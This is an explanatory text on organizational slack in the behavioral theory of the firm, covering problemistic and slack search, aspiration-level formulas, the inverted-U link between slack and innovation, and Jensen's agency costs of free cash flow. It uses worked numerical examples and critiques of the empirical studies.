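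Suppose the same company has a very good year. One of its engineers has long wanted to build an all-plastic pump, though she can't say who would buy it. The heads of other departments would question the project in a lean year, but now they mostly let it pass because they have favorite projects of their own. Cyert and March wrote that slack pays for innovations that "would not be approved in the face of scarcity" but have "strong subunit support". The pump may go ahead because the engineering department wants it, whether or not it helps the company as a whole. Since the project wasn't started to solve a problem, it won't end when one is solved.

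| | Problemistic search | Slack search |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Results below the aspiration level | Resources that nobody else has claimed |
| Who approves it | Managers who have to answer for the shortfall | Often the subunit that wants it, with little challenge from others |
| What people look for | A solution, usually close to current practice | Whatever interests them and might pay off later |
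| When it stops | When results recover or expectations fall | When the money runs out or another group claims it |

The looser standard for slack search isn't necessarily bad. A project with a small chance of a huge payoff in ten years won't repair this year's profit, so managers looking for a solution will reject it even if it is a good bet. Greve (2007), in *Exploration and exploitation in product innovation*, makes the related point that the two kinds of search affect exploration differently because exploring is riskier and less routine than improving what a firm already does.

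### The performance-feedback formulas

To test any of this, researchers have to decide when a firm is above or below its aspiration. They usually can't ask the managers, so they estimate the aspiration from published results. The historical aspiration level is a weighted average of the previous aspiration and the previous performance:

A(t) = w × A(t − 1) + (1 − w) × P(t − 1)

Here A is the aspiration, P is performance, t is the year, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the old aspiration. This is the same rule as in the earlier model of rising demands, with people closing a fraction 1 − w of the gap each year. The social aspiration level is simpler:

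S(t) = average performance of comparable firms in year t

In either case, the gap is performance minus aspiration, P(t) − A(t) or P(t) − S(t). Many researchers split the gap into two variables. One equals the gap when it is positive, the other equals it when it is negative, and each is zero otherwise. They can then estimate separately how firms respond to success and to failure.

Suppose the pump company judges itself by its return on assets, and w is 0.3.

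| Year | Return (%) | Historical aspiration (%) | Gap | Peer average (%) | Gap to peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.0 | +3.0 | 7 | +2 |
| 2 | 5 | 8.1 | −3.1 | 4 | +1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.9 | +0.1 | 6 | 0 |

In the first year the company beats its aspiration by 3 points and starts work on the plastic pump. Its aspiration then rises to 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.1 percent. In the second year the seals leak, the return falls to 5 percent, and the company misses its aspiration by 3.1 points. It would have missed by 1 point if its aspiration had stayed at 6 percent.

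The engineers now look for a new seal, and the plastic pump is at risk. Cyert and March thought that when scarcity revives bargaining, groups target activities whose contribution to the main goals is hard to calculate, such as research. In the third year the aspiration has dropped to about 5.9 percent, so a 6 percent return just counts as a success, although it would have been a clear failure a year earlier.

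The company also beat its peers in the second year, so its managers could disagree about whether there was a problem. Some may choose the comparison that makes them look better. Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler (2023), in *Unfinished business*, describe this as one of two explanations Audia and Greve gave in 2021 for why some firms respond weakly to poor results.

A company can also use slack to close the gap before anyone searches. If the company has $100 million of assets, a gap of 3.1 percentage points is $3.1 million of profit. It could cut that much surplus overhead and reach its aspiration of 8.1 percent without fixing the leaking seals. For this reason, Suzuki expects problemistic search to be less intense in firms with more slack.

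### Slack search when aspirations catch up

In 1981, Daniel Levinthal and James March built a computer simulation of an organization that looks for better technology, either by refining what it has or by trying something new. When the organization does better than its target, it uses the resulting slack to search under looser control. Its search strategy, search skill and aspirations change in response to its results.

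Because the aspirations move, success doesn't keep paying for slack search. The formula for the historical aspiration shows why. Suppose the pump company's return rises from 6 to 9 percent and stays there. With w at 0.3, the gap is 3 points in the first year, 0.9 in the second and 0.27 in the third. If the gap is what frees money for experiments, the engineer has about a year to build her plastic pump. With w at 0.9, the gap is still 2.43 points in the third year. Over all future years the gaps add up to

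3 ÷ (1 − w)

which is about 4.3 points in the first case and 30 in the second. A company whose people are slow to raise their expectations can therefore pay for about seven times as much slack search out of the same improvement.

This is only arithmetic, and a company could save its first-year surplus and spend it later. But it shows that slack differs from performance above the aspiration level, because a company can still have money from earlier years when the gap between its performance and its aspiration level has shrunk to nothing.

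### Whether managers look at the target or at failure

Cyert and March's theory suggests that people take more risks when they fall below their aspiration, because they want to catch up. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between gambles, makes the same prediction. Other researchers expected the reverse. Barry Staw and two colleagues argued in 1981 that a threat makes people anxious and rigid, so they consider fewer options. Lola Lopes argued in 1987 that most people have a strong need for security, which competes with their wish to recover their losses.

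James March and Zur Shapira thought poor performance could lead managers to take either more risk or less. Their 1987 review of studies of executives, *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, reported that managers pay little attention to estimates of probability and that their decisions depend heavily on which performance target they have in mind. In 1992 March and Shapira proposed a model with two targets, the aspiration level and the survival point, below which the organization fails. In a bad year, managers who are thinking about the aspiration level take more risk the further they fall below it, while those who are thinking about survival take less because they see the organization moving closer to failure.

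The model needs a rule for which target managers focus on, the aspiration level or the survival point. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, suggest that managers focus on whichever is closer, and that a large stock of resources lowers the survival point because a rich firm can get through more bad years.

| | Few resources | Many resources |
|---|---|---|
| Survival point | 1% | −12% |
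| Distance above survival point | 2 | 15 |
| Distance below aspiration | 5 | 5 |
| Target that gets attention | Survival | Aspiration |
| Response to a further fall | Less risk | More risk |

Under this rule, attention switches halfway between the two targets, at

(aspiration + survival point) ÷ 2

which is 4.5 percent for the poor firm and −2 percent for the rich one. The poor firm's managers would gamble to catch up only while the return was between 4.5 and 8 percent. The rich firm's managers would do so all the way down to −2 percent, and below that they would become cautious too. Slack here raises risk-taking by keeping failure out of mind.

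But slack can also reduce risk-taking. If the rich firm cut enough surplus overhead to report 8.5 percent, its managers would be just above their aspiration, and a bold project could easily put them below it again. They would have the money for the project but less reason to try it. To predict how slack will affect risk-taking, a researcher has to know which target the managers are watching, and accounting data don't record that.

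*Aspirations or survival* (Ross, 2021) tested the idea in four randomized experiments, a method that can control attention directly. In the first, people focusing on an aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below it than when they were above it. Random assignment rules out the explanation that bolder people ended up in one group, but it doesn't show whether a board of directors would behave the same way with a real factory at stake.

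### Expanding a shipyard after a bad year

Audia and Greve tested their version on 11 Japanese shipbuilders listed on the Tokyo and Osaka stock exchanges between 1974 and 1995, using 178 yearly observations. They measured risk-taking by factory expansion. Shipyard equipment is specialized and hard to sell, and these firms guaranteed their workers lifetime employment, so a firm that expanded before a slump could not easily shed the extra equipment or workers.

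They used the number of employees, which ranged from 538 at Naikai to 78,104 at Mitsubishi, as a proxy for resources. The best-fitting weight for historical aspirations was 0.1 for return on equity (profit relative to the owners' stake) and 0.3 for return on assets, which suggests that managers updated their expectations quickly.

Across all the firms, Audia and Greve found that falling further below the historical aspiration for return on equity had no significant effect on how much machinery a firm had, but small and large firms responded in opposite ways. They estimated that a further drop of 10 percentage points was associated with about 7 percent less machinery at the smallest firm and about 31 percent more at the largest. Both effects were statistically significant.

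The findings were weaker for a broader measure that also included buildings and the workforce. Small firms again cut back after poor performance, but large firms expanded only when the researchers measured performance by return on equity. With return on assets, the large firms' response was too uncertain to distinguish from none. Large firms also expanded less overall on this measure, which Audia and Greve attribute to inertia from a big company's extra layers of approval.

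Comparison with other shipbuilders made no difference. Audia and Greve suggest that managers saw their own yards as too unusual to compare. They contrast shipyards with radio stations, which are more alike and among which Greve found strong peer effects in 1998.

Audia and Greve still found the difference between small and large firms after controlling for operating cash flow, which suggests that small firms didn't just lack the cash to expand. They also found that expansion was more dangerous for small firms. After expanding, small firms spent a larger share of their cash on interest and their debts rose, while large firms showed no significant change.

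The bigger problem is that size, like a year's profit, doesn't measure slack. Mitsubishi's managers might also have expected a bank or the government to rescue them. The study supports the idea that distance from failure affects risk-taking, but offers less evidence on whether spare resources create that distance. It also leaves out 12 unlisted shipbuilders because their accounts weren't available. Two of them failed during the period, so the study may miss some of the yards for which survival mattered most.

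### Research spending as search

Many studies measure search by research and development (R&D), usually by R&D intensity, which is R&D spending divided by sales or a similar measure of size.

Greve (2003), in *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, also studied shipbuilders, and separated the decision to develop a new product from the decision to launch it. He expected both poor performance and slack to increase research, the first through problemistic search and the second through slack search. Launching a product is riskier, and he expected managers to accept that risk when performance was low. As he expected, high performance reduced both research intensity and launches, and high slack increased research intensity.

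For the pump company, this would mean that the plastic pump gets built in a good year and goes on sale in a bad one. Greve (2003), in *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm*, separates search from risk-taking in the same way for investment in production assets. Either a shortfall or slack can start a search, but it is the shortfall that makes managers more willing to take a risk on what they find.

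Chen and Miller (2007), in *Situational and institutional determinants of firms' R&D search intensity*, extended March and Shapira's idea by letting attention shift among bankruptcy, aspirations and slack. They found that research intensity varied with all three, and that the focus of attention appeared to differ between firms in different situations. They also found that each firm had its own stable pattern of research spending. Some firms spend a lot on research every year because they always have. Chen and Miller call this habit institutionalized search, and it has little to do with recent failures or windfalls.

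Later writers disagree about what happens to successful firms. Gentry's (2012) *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts and analyst coverage* cites Chen and Miller among studies in which firms cut research intensity once they exceed their aspirations. Blettner and colleagues list the same paper among those in which successful firms may innovate more.

Chen's dissertation, *Firms' technological search behaviors*, found that search increased with distance from the aspiration level in either direction. A firm whose performance rises from well below its aspiration level to just above it would therefore search less, but would search more again if its performance kept rising. Problemistic search could explain the decrease, and slack search the later increase.

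Managers also look ahead. Chen (2008), in *Determinants of firms' backward- and forward-looking R&D search behavior*, studied the research spending of American manufacturers from 1980 to 2001. Firms that had missed their target searched even more if they expected to miss it again the following year, and less if they expected to recover. The pump company might therefore do little about a return of 5 percent if it thought the new seal had already solved the problem.

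Suzuki (2015), in *Organizational slack, search antecedents, and R&D*, argues that slack has no single effect on research because firms do research for different reasons. He makes three predictions, without data to test them:

- Slack strengthens the connection between past and present research, because managers with enough money spend less time fighting over it and can keep earlier commitments.
- Slack weakens the response to competitors' research, because a comfortable firm pays less attention to what others are doing.
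- Slack strengthens the response to a shortfall, because a failed project is less likely to endanger the firm.

If he is right, a company that does research mainly to keep up with rivals would do more of it with less slack. That is surprising advice, and it would be good to have evidence before following it. The third prediction seems to conflict with his earlier argument that slack makes problemistic search less intense, but both can be true if slack makes reported shortfalls rarer and makes firms more willing to take risks in response to those that remain. A study of only firms with a shortfall would then find that slack increases research, while a study of all firms might find the opposite.

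### What the combined studies find

Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies showing how performance below the aspiration level affected firms' risk-taking. Firms took more risk as performance worsened in four of them, but less in the other two, Miller and Bromiley (1990) and Wiseman and Bromiley (1996). Neither pair of researchers had predicted this. The firms in the 1996 study were already in decline, so their managers may well have been thinking about survival.

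Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler (2021) combined 113 studies in *Organizational responses to performance feedback* and concluded that much of the disagreement disappears once researchers account for the kind of feedback, the action a firm takes and the conditions it faces.

Verver and colleagues combined 263 estimates from 156 studies in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback–Response Relationship*. The combined effects ranged from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on factors such as the firm's age, its ownership and the turbulence of its environment. If these are correlations, as is common in this kind of work, even the largest accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in how firms respond. Such a small average could mean that firms respond strongly but in opposite directions, as the shipbuilders did, or that performance feedback doesn't matter very much.

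Blettner and colleagues (2023) used 205 studies to examine the role of decision-makers. Executives' experience and expertise affected how firms responded to results below their aspirations, while pay and incentives affected how they responded to results above them. Kotiloglu, Blettner and Lechler (2024), in *Integrating national culture into the organizational performance feedback theory*, have since questioned whether findings from one culture can be compared with those from another. This is a fair concern, because the theory relies heavily on studies of American manufacturers and Japanese shipyards.

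### Why studies of slack and risk disagree

Singh's 1986 study found that slack was associated with more risk-taking, while Bromiley's *Testing a causal model of corporate risk taking and performance* (1991) found that it was associated with less. Audia and Greve point out that both studies assumed performance had the same effect on risk above and below the aspiration level. If the effects differ, the average effect depends on how many firms in the sample were performing below their aspiration level.

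The studies also define risk differently. Bromiley used the spread of analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings, which shows how uncertain outsiders are about those earnings. Others use the variance of a company's past returns, which slack can reduce even if managers take the same risks. Suppose a business earns 12, 4 and 8 in three years, a variance of about 10.7. A firm with slack might add 2 of extra staff costs in the good year and cut 2 in the bad one, and so report 10, 6 and 8. Its variance would then be about 2.7. A researcher could conclude that slack had made the managers cautious, when they had only smoothed the accounts.

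Research intensity, which is research spending divided by sales, has the same weakness as the overhead ratio. It rises if sales fall and research spending stays the same, which looks like problemistic search even though the firm is not searching any harder.

Acquisitions are easier to date and involve risk, but a chief executive may buy a competitor because he wants to run a larger company. Economists who worry about managers' self-interest would expect slack to increase such purchases and reduce research, so studies of acquisitions and studies of research could get opposite results from the same firms.

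Different types of slack may also have different effects. Unabsorbed slack can fund an experiment immediately. Absorbed slack already belongs to a department, and Suzuki's 2013 review suggests that the department may use it to tolerate a problem it would otherwise have to solve. Suzuki leaves out potential slack because he thinks it unrealistic to fund innovation by borrowing, though Bromiley and others include it. Palmer and Wiseman (1999) argue that firms try to keep a certain amount of slack and start searching when they fall below it, in which case the shortage is itself the problem that starts the search.

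Causation is the hardest thing to establish, because success creates slack. *In Harsh and Slack Times* (Klueter and Monteiro, 2011) warns firms about this problem when they imitate high performers that look outside for new technology. Some of those high performers may have begun searching only after success gave them the money to do it.

Greve's results show how much this can matter, since high performance reduced research while high slack increased it. Suppose each extra point of performance directly lowers research by 0.4, but also adds 0.5 units of slack, and each unit of slack raises research by 0.6. The total effect of performance is

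−0.4 + (0.5 × 0.6) = −0.1

A researcher who left out slack would find that performance hardly mattered. If each unit of slack raised research by 0.9 instead, the total effect of success would be +0.05, so success would seem to encourage research slightly. The direct effect of success on managers would be the same in both cases.

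## Slack and innovation: the inverted-U relationship

Research spending measures how much effort a firm puts into searching for innovations, but not whether that effort produces any. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied innovation itself and argued that both too little and too much slack can hinder it.

Nohria and Gulati were trying to settle an old argument about whether slack helps innovation. Supporters said that slack lets people try projects that might lead to something important. Opponents said that it makes people less keen to innovate and encourages wasteful spending on research. Nohria and Gulati thought both sides had a point, because as slack increases, people experiment more, but managers also become less strict about which projects to start and which to stop. Nohria and Gulati therefore predicted that innovation would follow an inverted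 U, rising at first and then falling as slack increased.

Nohria and Gulati (1997) concluded in *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* that managers should ask how much slack is best for innovation instead of whether slack is good for it.

### How two steady effects produce a peak

Suppose each unit of slack, S, lets a department run one more experimental project. Under strict management each project would be worth 1.2. But each unit of slack also makes managers a little more lenient, which takes 0.1 off the value of every project. If routine work contributes another 2, then

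innovation = 2 + S × (1.2 − 0.1S) = 2 + 1.2S − 0.1S²

| Slack | Projects | Value of each | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The number of projects rises steadily and their value falls steadily, but innovation peaks at six projects. The seventh is worth 0.5, but the leniency that comes with it lowers the combined value of the other six by 0.6. A manager who judged projects one at a time would still approve every one up to the eleventh, so the department could go well past its best level of slack without anyone approving a project that looked bad.

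Other assumptions give other shapes. Suzuki finds it unclear why the curve should be an inverted U rather than a U, and points to a 1997 study in which Wiseman and Catanach argued for a U-shaped relationship between slack and risk-taking. Innovation could follow a U too. Suppose a drug company can't begin a clinical trial with less than $50 million. With $20 million to spare, its managers may have relaxed their control of existing projects, but they can't afford the trial. More slack would hurt innovation up to $50 million and might help it after that.

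### The survey of 264 departments

Nohria and Gulati tested their prediction on 264 functional departments of two multinational corporations. They measured slack using managers' estimates of how much output would fall if staff time or budget were cut by 10%.

This measures slack against production needs, not against what it takes to keep people. A department that overpays its engineers but keeps them busy would produce less if it lost a tenth of their time, so its answer to the question about time would suggest that it had little slack.

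The data supported the prediction, with less innovation at both extremes of slack. Studying departments has an advantage over studying whole companies, because departments are where people propose many projects and managers approve or reject them. Departments in two companies also have more in common than a carmaker and a bank do, but two companies are weak evidence about companies in general.

The harder problem is that the study relies on what managers reported at one time. Suppose a department finds a way to inspect parts in half the time. Its manager now has spare staff, so she reports both an innovation and a lot of slack, even though the innovation came first. Another department may have no slack because three troubled projects are using up everyone's time.

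More cheerful managers may also exaggerate both their innovations and their ability to cope with cuts. This would make innovation seem to rise with slack, but it can't easily explain why innovation falls when slack is high.

Slow work might produce the downward half of the curve even if slack did no harm. A research laboratory could lose a tenth of its staff's time without producing less this year, because the damage would only show in five years, so its manager's answers would suggest plenty of slack. If laboratories like this also had few finished innovations to report, their results could link high slack with low innovation.

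### Whether the curve turns down

Researchers usually look for an inverted U by fitting an equation with a squared term:

innovation = b₀ + b₁S + b₂S²

If b₂ is negative and statistically significant, the curve bends downward, but it doesn't necessarily decline over the observed range of slack. Its slope is b₁ + 2b₂S, so it peaks at S = −b₁ ÷ (2b₂) and declines within the data only if some departments have more slack than that.

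In the earlier example, innovation peaks when slack is 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6. Suppose the departments in a survey have slack scores from 1 to 7. Innovation rises by 2.5 between 1 and 6, then falls by only 0.1 between 6 and 7, where the slope reaches −0.2. A curve that never falls, such as 3.1 + 1.3 ln(S), would fit the same departments almost as well.

| Slack | Inverted U | Curve that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
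| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.1 |

Between 1 and 7 the two curves are never more than about a third of a point apart, which would be hard to detect in managers' survey answers. But if the first curve is right, a department with slack of 10 should give up four units, whereas if the second is right, it would lose some innovation by doing so.

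In 2010 the economists Jo Thori Lind and Halvor Mehlum proposed a stricter test for an inverted U, which requires the slope to be significantly positive at the lowest level of slack in the data and significantly negative at the highest. If the slope of −0.2 at 7 had a standard error of 0.15, the ratio of the slope to its standard error would be about −1.3. This survey would then fail, because the ratio must be below roughly −1.65 to pass at the usual 5 percent level. If the departments ranged up to 10, where the slope is −0.8, even a standard error of 0.3 would give a ratio of −2.7, and the survey would pass.

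This test still assumes that the curve is a parabola, which has to turn somewhere. When researchers fit a parabola to data that merely level off, it may turn before the data end. In 2018, the behavioral scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed a two-line test that avoids this assumption. It splits the data at a breakpoint and fits a straight line to each side. The test supports an inverted U only if the first line rises and the second falls, both significantly. An algorithm picks the breakpoint to improve the chance of detecting a real reversal. The lines measure only whether innovation rises or falls on average in each part of the data, so the true relationship doesn't have to consist of two straight lines.

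Nohria and Gulati published their study more than a decade before either test, and later work gives reason to doubt that the decline they found would pass. Lewis (2013), in *A Review and Analysis of the Effects of Financial Slack*, cites Herold, Jayaraman and Narayanaswamy (2006), in *What is the Relationship between Organizational Slack and Innovation?*, for the point that innovation may just grow more slowly at very high levels of slack. Lewis adds that the evidence for an actual decline relies on a few outliers. Those outliers would largely determine the slope at the top end in Lind and Mehlum's test, and could strongly affect the second line in Simonsohn's. The evidence therefore supports a rise that levels off better than it supports a rise followed by a fall.

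In a 1991 meta-analysis, Fariborz Damanpour found a positive association between slack and innovation, but an average correlation measures only the linear trend. It would be positive if innovation kept rising with slack, and also if the relationship were an inverted U with most firms to the left of the peak.

### Finding the best amount

Even if the peak is real, managers can't use it unless they know where it is. Lewis argues that following the theory in effect means holding about as much slack as similar firms do. But competitors may keep their reserves secret, and an average doesn't account for a firm's own projects. He suggests comparing spare cash with research spending. A reserve of $10 million is large for a firm that spends $5 million a year on research and small for one that spends $200 million.

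The number of projects also matters, and Lewis gives reasons why having more of them could either lower or raise the slack each one needs. A firm with many projects might need less slack for each, because good luck on one can offset bad luck on another. Suppose the cost of a project typically varies by $10 million (one standard deviation) around its budget. If four such projects are independent, their total cost varies by $20 million, not $40 million, so the firm needs about half as large a reserve per project. But four projects are harder to plan and coordinate than one, which could make each more likely to go over budget. Projects that depend on the same technology may also fail together.

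Lewis finds a similar disagreement about when firms need more slack. A new project has the most unsolved technical problems, but a project close to completion is more expensive to correct. A firm could therefore need more slack at either stage, and the best amount could change even if its managers remained equally disciplined.

### Tests on company accounts

Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, repeated the 1996 test on US companies listed between 1993 and 2011, using financial data instead of a survey. They in effect compared each company with itself in other years and adjusted for years when companies in general spent more or less on research. They found a similar curve, which held even during economic downturns.

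However, their study measured innovation by spending on research and development. If too much slack makes managers approve weak projects, that spending should rise. A decline in spending at high levels of slack needs a different explanation, such as managers becoming too comfortable to bother with research or using the money for acquisitions.

Mousa and Chowdhury's *Organizational slack effects on innovation* (2014) covers the same years but predicts that research investment simply rises with slack. It reports that companies with excess financial resources tend to invest more. This can fit the inverted U if most companies are to the left of the peak.

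The figures in this second paper suggest that few companies are past the curve's turning point. Across 7,729 yearly observations, financial slack averaged 2.8 on the paper's measure, but the median was 1.1 and three-quarters of the observations were no higher than about 2.5. The average was above most of the sample because a few companies had enormous amounts of slack. Those few companies could determine where a fitted parabola turns, or whether it turns at all.

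The same paper divides research spending by total assets, which include cash, and this creates another problem in identifying a peak. Suppose a company with $200 million of assets spends $10 million a year on research, or 5 percent. If it raises $100 million and leaves the money in the bank, the ratio drops to 3.3 percent, though research spending hasn't changed. With enough companies like this, the drop in the ratio alone could produce the downward half of an inverted U.

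*Does Slack Impact Innovation Productivity?* (2024) comes closer to testing discipline because it measures the extra revenue associated with a given increase in research spending. Weak projects should lower this return even when they raise spending. The study followed 449 manufacturing firms over six years and found an inverted U for available slack, but no significant relationship for recoverable or potential slack.

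This gives Nohria and Gulati's argument some support, but they asked about spare staff time, which is closer to recoverable slack, and the 2024 study found nothing for that kind. A six-year study may also miss the best projects. Mousa and Chowdhury cite an estimate that an innovative drug takes an average of 12 years and $800 million to develop, so a company could look unproductive for all six years while developing one.

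### Spare staff, idle machines and types of innovation

Malen (2015), in *Motivating and Enabling Firm Innovation Effort*, argues that idle staff and machines give a firm a reason to innovate, while spare cash gives it the means. He draws on Edith Penrose's idea that managers want to find uses for resources they are already paying for. A pump maker whose casting machine stands idle half the week has a reason to design another product with cast parts, but it still needs cash to pay for the design work.

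Malen examined 2,231 US manufacturers from 2000 to 2014. Firms with more surplus staff or equipment had higher research intensity, and both relationships were stronger in firms that also had more financial slack. He concludes that a competitor with a lot of cash may not use it to develop anything new unless it also has people or equipment to spare.

Surplus staff are hard to recognize. The usual measure, which Malen builds on, compares a firm's employees per dollar of sales with the figure for its industry. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and sales of $250 million, or 4 employees per million dollars, the same as its industry. If it hires 200 scientists for a new laboratory, the figure rises to 4.8 and the firm appears to have surplus staff. Its research spending also rises, but only because the employees counted as surplus are the new scientists.

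Suzuki, by contrast, thinks the effect of slack depends on the kind of innovation a firm is attempting. In exploitative innovation, a firm refines what it already knows, as when the pump maker improves a leaking seal. In exploratory innovation, it looks for knowledge outside its current business, as with the all-plastic pump. Suzuki expects slack to reduce exploitative innovation by weakening problemistic search, and to increase exploratory innovation through slack search.

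He offers no data for this, but it could produce an inverted U even if every project was well managed. Suppose the first few units of slack add a lot of exploration and later ones add less, while each unit reduces refinement by the same amount. Total innovation could then rise and later fall. A count of new products that didn't separate improved pumps from plastic ones wouldn't show whether this or a loss of discipline caused the decline.

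### Slack time

Some companies deliberately give their employees spare time. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?*, 3M credits the Post-it Note to its 1948 decision to let employees spend 15 percent of their paid time on side projects. Google says its 20 percent rule produced Gmail, AdSense and Google Earth. These successes don't show whether such programs are worthwhile on average, because failed side projects rarely get written about. The programs also take a lot of staff time, since a 20 percent rule uses the equivalent of 200 full-time jobs for every 1,000 engineers.

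Few companies have kept such programs going. One reason may be that the time isn't really spare. *Rhetorical or Genuine Slack Time?* (2024) looked at research and development organizations and found that free time tends to come in waves, when people's main work slows and their own creativity rises. In many organizations, people had taken on too much work to use the time well. A fixed slot every Friday afternoon could easily miss the weeks when someone has an idea and the time to work on it.

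McDonald (2012), in *Informal Slack in Organisations*, found the same problem in about 30 interviews at six British companies. A large spirits company had created a full-time innovation manager post, but two years later the manager was still trying to get rid of duties from his old job. At a family software firm, the couple in charge spent 24 hours at a country hotel once a year to think about strategy, out of reach of staff and customers.

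McDonald deliberately asked people about innovation rather than slack. At the end, she asked what they would do first to encourage innovation if they could do anything. By far the most common answer was time, and many specified time with no set procedure or product attached. Most of the research, by contrast, treats money as the purest form of slack. But all six companies in the study already considered themselves innovative, and people can be wrong about what would help them.

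*Slack Time and Innovation* (Goldfarb, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) studied the use of free time by comparing college breaks with working weeks on Kickstarter, a website where people ask the public to fund their projects. More projects appeared in college areas during breaks, and the increase was largest among the very good and the very bad ones. Projects launched during breaks also tended to be more complex and to have larger teams.

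One explanation for slack's effect on innovation is that when people have spare time, they start on ideas they would otherwise have dismissed, put more effort into each idea, and can more easily find a time to meet as a group. Slack therefore produces more bad projects and more excellent ones, and could raise or lower their average quality.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of managers, because colleges set their holidays long before anyone has the idea for a particular board game. Some people may only have moved a launch forward by a few weeks, though, and a student with a free month is very different from a department with a budget. The public can also refuse to pay for a bad idea on Kickstarter, however much free time its creator has, whereas in a firm the managers who should reject bad ideas may have slack too, which could make them less strict.

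### Whether every good thing has a peak

Pierce and Aguinis (2013), in *The Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect in Management*, argue that the inverted U is one case of a general pattern in management, in which every apparently beneficial cause reaches a point after which more of it stops helping and often does harm. Their other examples include conscientious employees, detailed planning and fast growth. On this view, many studies report a straight line because their samples don't include extreme cases. A survey of firms with very little slack, for example, would show only the rising part of the curve.

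Pierce and Aguinis's claim is almost certainly true of slack at some extreme. A department with 500 people and work for five probably won't be very innovative. But this doesn't tell us whether any real department is past the peak, and they leave the location of the peak to more specific theories. Their claim is also hard to test, because a plateau and a decline in innovation both count as the effect, while a rise may only mean that the sample stopped short of the peak. The claim gives a reason to look for a decline in the slack data, but it can't make up for weak evidence of one.

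A curve can also appear when researchers add together types of slack that have opposite effects. Suppose firms keep their first six units of slack as cash, and anything beyond that goes into surplus head office staff. Suppose also that

innovation = 2 + 0.6 × cash − 0.3 × surplus staff

| Total slack | Cash | Surplus staff | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 5.6 |
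| 8 | 6 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 4.4 |

Innovation rises and then falls as total slack increases, though adding cash always increases innovation and adding head office staff always reduces it. The decline is real and would pass both statistical tests with a large enough sample. But a firm with slack of 10 would do better to turn its surplus staff into cash than to reduce its total slack to 6.

Nohria and Gulati asked about both staff time and budgets, so mixing the two could have contributed to their result. It can't fully explain the result, since the 2024 study found an inverted U for available slack alone. That study's null result for recoverable slack also doesn't support the idea that surplus staff harm innovation. *A reexamination of the organizational slack and innovation relationship* examined combinations of slack types in 437 manufacturing firms. Innovation was higher in firms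 with moderately high internal slack and borrowing power. It was lowest in firms with low to moderately low levels of every type, which suggests that very lean firms are at a disadvantage whether or not high slack also reduces innovation.

Pierce and Aguinis also say that going past the peak is always undesirable, because at best it wastes resources. For slack, this would be true only if innovation were its sole purpose. In the first example, the department's innovation peaked at a slack level of 6. Raising slack to 8 lowers innovation from 5.6 to 5.2, but the department may be right to accept that if it needs the extra slack to keep its production and sales managers from fighting over the same machine.

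## How owners, budgets and competition penalize slack

The spare machine that keeps the production and sales managers' demands from conflicting costs money that the owners could have taken as a dividend or headquarters could have given to another division. A competitor without one can charge less. Economists who regard slack as waste expect at least one of the three, owners, headquarters or competitors, to get rid of it.

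### Cash that owners want back

Managers who run a firm for its owners may spend money in ways the owners wouldn't. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined agency costs, which are roughly what owners lose this way plus what they spend trying to prevent it. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, applied the idea to companies with free cash flow, which he defined as the cash left over after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs.

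Suppose a company brings in $100 million in a year and has $60 million of worthwhile projects, leaving $40 million of free cash flow. Its managers spend the $40 million on a business that earns 5 percent, or $2 million a year. Because the owners could earn 10 percent elsewhere, that income is worth only $20 million to them. They have lost $20 million, even though the new business makes a profit.

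Free cash flow and slack are different. A company that overpays everyone has slack but might have no free cash flow, because free cash flow is calculated after those payments are made.

Jensen argued that managers hold on to cash because paying it out leaves them with less to control and because their pay tends to rise with sales. He added that many firms reward middle managers with promotions, which require new positions and therefore growth. In Cyert and March's terms, growth is a side payment to the middle managers, and the owners bear the cost.

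Jensen's remedy was debt. Managers can break a promise to pay higher dividends, but lenders can take a company that misses its payments to bankruptcy court. If the company borrows $350 million at 10 percent and gives the money to its shareholders, it owes $35 million a year in interest, and its managers have only $5 million of free cash flow left to misspend. But if cash coming in drops to $80 million, the company has $45 million after interest and can't fund all $60 million of its good projects. Jensen acknowledged that debt has costs, and thought its discipline mattered most in companies with large cash flows and few prospects for growth.

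Jensen found some support for his argument in share prices. When companies exchanged new debt for their own shares, the share price rose by an average of 21.9 percent in two days, and when they did the reverse, it fell by 9.9 percent. The tax deduction for interest could explain part of this, but he noted that prices also rose after some exchanges that had no effect on taxes.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring, although what the industry found was worth an estimated 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought companies in retailing and office equipment, which they knew little about. Cutting back would have threatened many careers, so he thought it often happened only in a crisis, such as a takeover bid. Shareholders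 gained more than $17 billion in total from three oil mergers.

Shareholders' gains from a takeover may come partly from other members of the coalition. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that a new owner can profit by breaking unwritten promises to employees. If older workers accepted low pay when young in return for higher pay later, their high wages are deferred pay rather than slack.

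### What managers do when owners lose power

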